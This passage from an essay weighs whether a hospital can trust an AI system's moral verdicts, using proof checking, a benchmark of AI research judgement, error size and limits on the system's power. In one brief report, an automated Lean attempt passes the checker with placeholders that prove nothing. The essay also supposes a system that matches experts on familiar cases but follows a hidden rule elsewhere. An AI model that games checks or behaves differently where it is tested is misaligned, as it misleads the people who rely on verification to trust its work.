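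Even proofs need people who understand what they are checking. According to Park, one team's automated attempt to write the disproof in Lean filled gaps with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Another team succeeded only by assuming two deep theorems without proof. Park still wants machines that reason about serious matters to state their most important claims in a form other programs can check, but warns that a valid proof can start from false premises.

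This suggests a way to accept some moral conclusions that nobody can follow. Suppose that the system derives its recommendation from six moral principles that the hospital already accepts, together with agreed facts. The derivation is a million lines long, but independent checkers confirm every step. The doctors cannot follow the argument, but they understand everything it starts from. If they are 95% confident in each principle and certain of the facts, the chance that all six principles are true, and therefore the conclusion too, is at least

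1 − (6 × 0.05) = 0.70.

With twenty such principles, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, because twenty small doubts could add up to complete doubt. The doctors could also reason backwards. If throwing away a usable kidney seems obviously wrong, they could take the proof as evidence that one of their six principles is false.

Park writes that no institution can stand behind a verdict that no human understands. This seems too strict for the six principles, which the hospital could publish and Ben could dispute. It fits the original case better, where no human can understand at least one of the moral premises. A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows, but nobody can say whether that premise is true.

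The remaining option is to judge the system by its past moral conclusions. McGrath pointed out in 2008 that people can identify good weather forecasters by comparing their forecasts with the weather, but have no similar check on who is reliable about disputed moral questions. Instead, they usually check whether someone agrees with people whose judgement they trust.

A recent test of research judgement illustrates how difficult that is, although it was not about ethics. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Nobody could run all the research to find out, so the standard was the opinion of experienced researchers. Ten of them scored 135 proposals written by a model. Four researchers assessed each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

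Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher out of five. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60%, or about 55 pairs, while guessing would match 46 on average. Every other model scored within the range of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

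The test conditions may partly explain the low scores. A comment on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers initially had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each.

A low score for agreement could mean that a model's judgement is better than the experts'. That is unlikely here, because swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. But the score alone could not rule it out. Two machines could each agree with a panel of ethicists on 80 moral cases out of 100. One might be wrong about the remaining 20, while the other is right about them and the panel is mistaken. Both would get the same score, so it could not show which machine's judgement was more trustworthy.

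Higher agreement among the panel doesn't solve this. If the hospital tests its system only on cases where the panel is confident and united, such as whether a surgeon may sell a kidney to the highest bidder, a perfect score shows that the system handles easy cases well, but the hospital wants help with hard ones. A system could learn to reproduce the panel's views on familiar cases and apply a quite different rule to unfamiliar ones.

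Hindsight might be a better test. If the system had condemned ten practices that everyone accepted at the time, and people later came to agree with it about all ten, that would be impressive evidence of its reliability, as it was for Enoch's citizen. The evidence would be weaker if the system itself had changed people's minds, and ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge dilemma shows how easily that can happen. It would also cover only moral truths whose grounds people could understand, because they would have come to agree for reasons they understood. Trusting the system about the kidney would mean assuming that it is also reliable where no one can check it.

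### How bad the mistakes could be

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that even if a machine made moral decisions as well as a person or better 99.99% of the time, people should still hesitate to accept its decisions. Human judgement is biased and inconsistent, but in fairly predictable ways, and there is a limit to how insane a balanced person's mistake will be. A machine's mistake may have no such limit. He gives the example of two simple pricing programs that responded to each other until a book about flies was priced at $23 million, far more than even a greedy bookseller would have asked.

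The size of the mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose that surgeons decide wrongly one time in ten, and that each mistake costs one life. The average loss is 0.1 lives per decision. A machine that errs once in 10,000 decisions does equally badly if its average mistake costs 1,000 lives, since

0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1.

Testing is unlikely to reveal whether its mistakes are that bad. By the rule of three, the hospital would need to run about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that the system fails less than once in 10,000 cases. Those tests would contain no failures, so nobody could learn from them what a failure looks like.

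A reader who commented on the post doubted that human mistakes are any more limited than a machine's. He thought that only a lack of means stops a person or a machine intent on destruction. Twentieth-century history supports him, since dictators with ordinary human minds killed millions of people. But they needed the help of many others, some of whom could recognise what was happening and refuse. People who had learned to follow a machine without understanding it would have less reason to refuse, because an atrocity and a profound moral insight might look equally strange to them.

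The comment also suggests limiting what the system can do. A system that can only rank patients for one kidney cannot lose 1,000 lives in a single decision, however bizarre its reasoning. The hospital could let it choose between Anna and Ben but require independent human reasons before anyone discards an organ. The doctors might reasonably follow a recommendation they did not understand if the step was small and reversible, such as delaying an operation by an hour. The drawback is that if the system ever discovered that some drastic and repugnant act was right, the doctors would refuse to carry it out.
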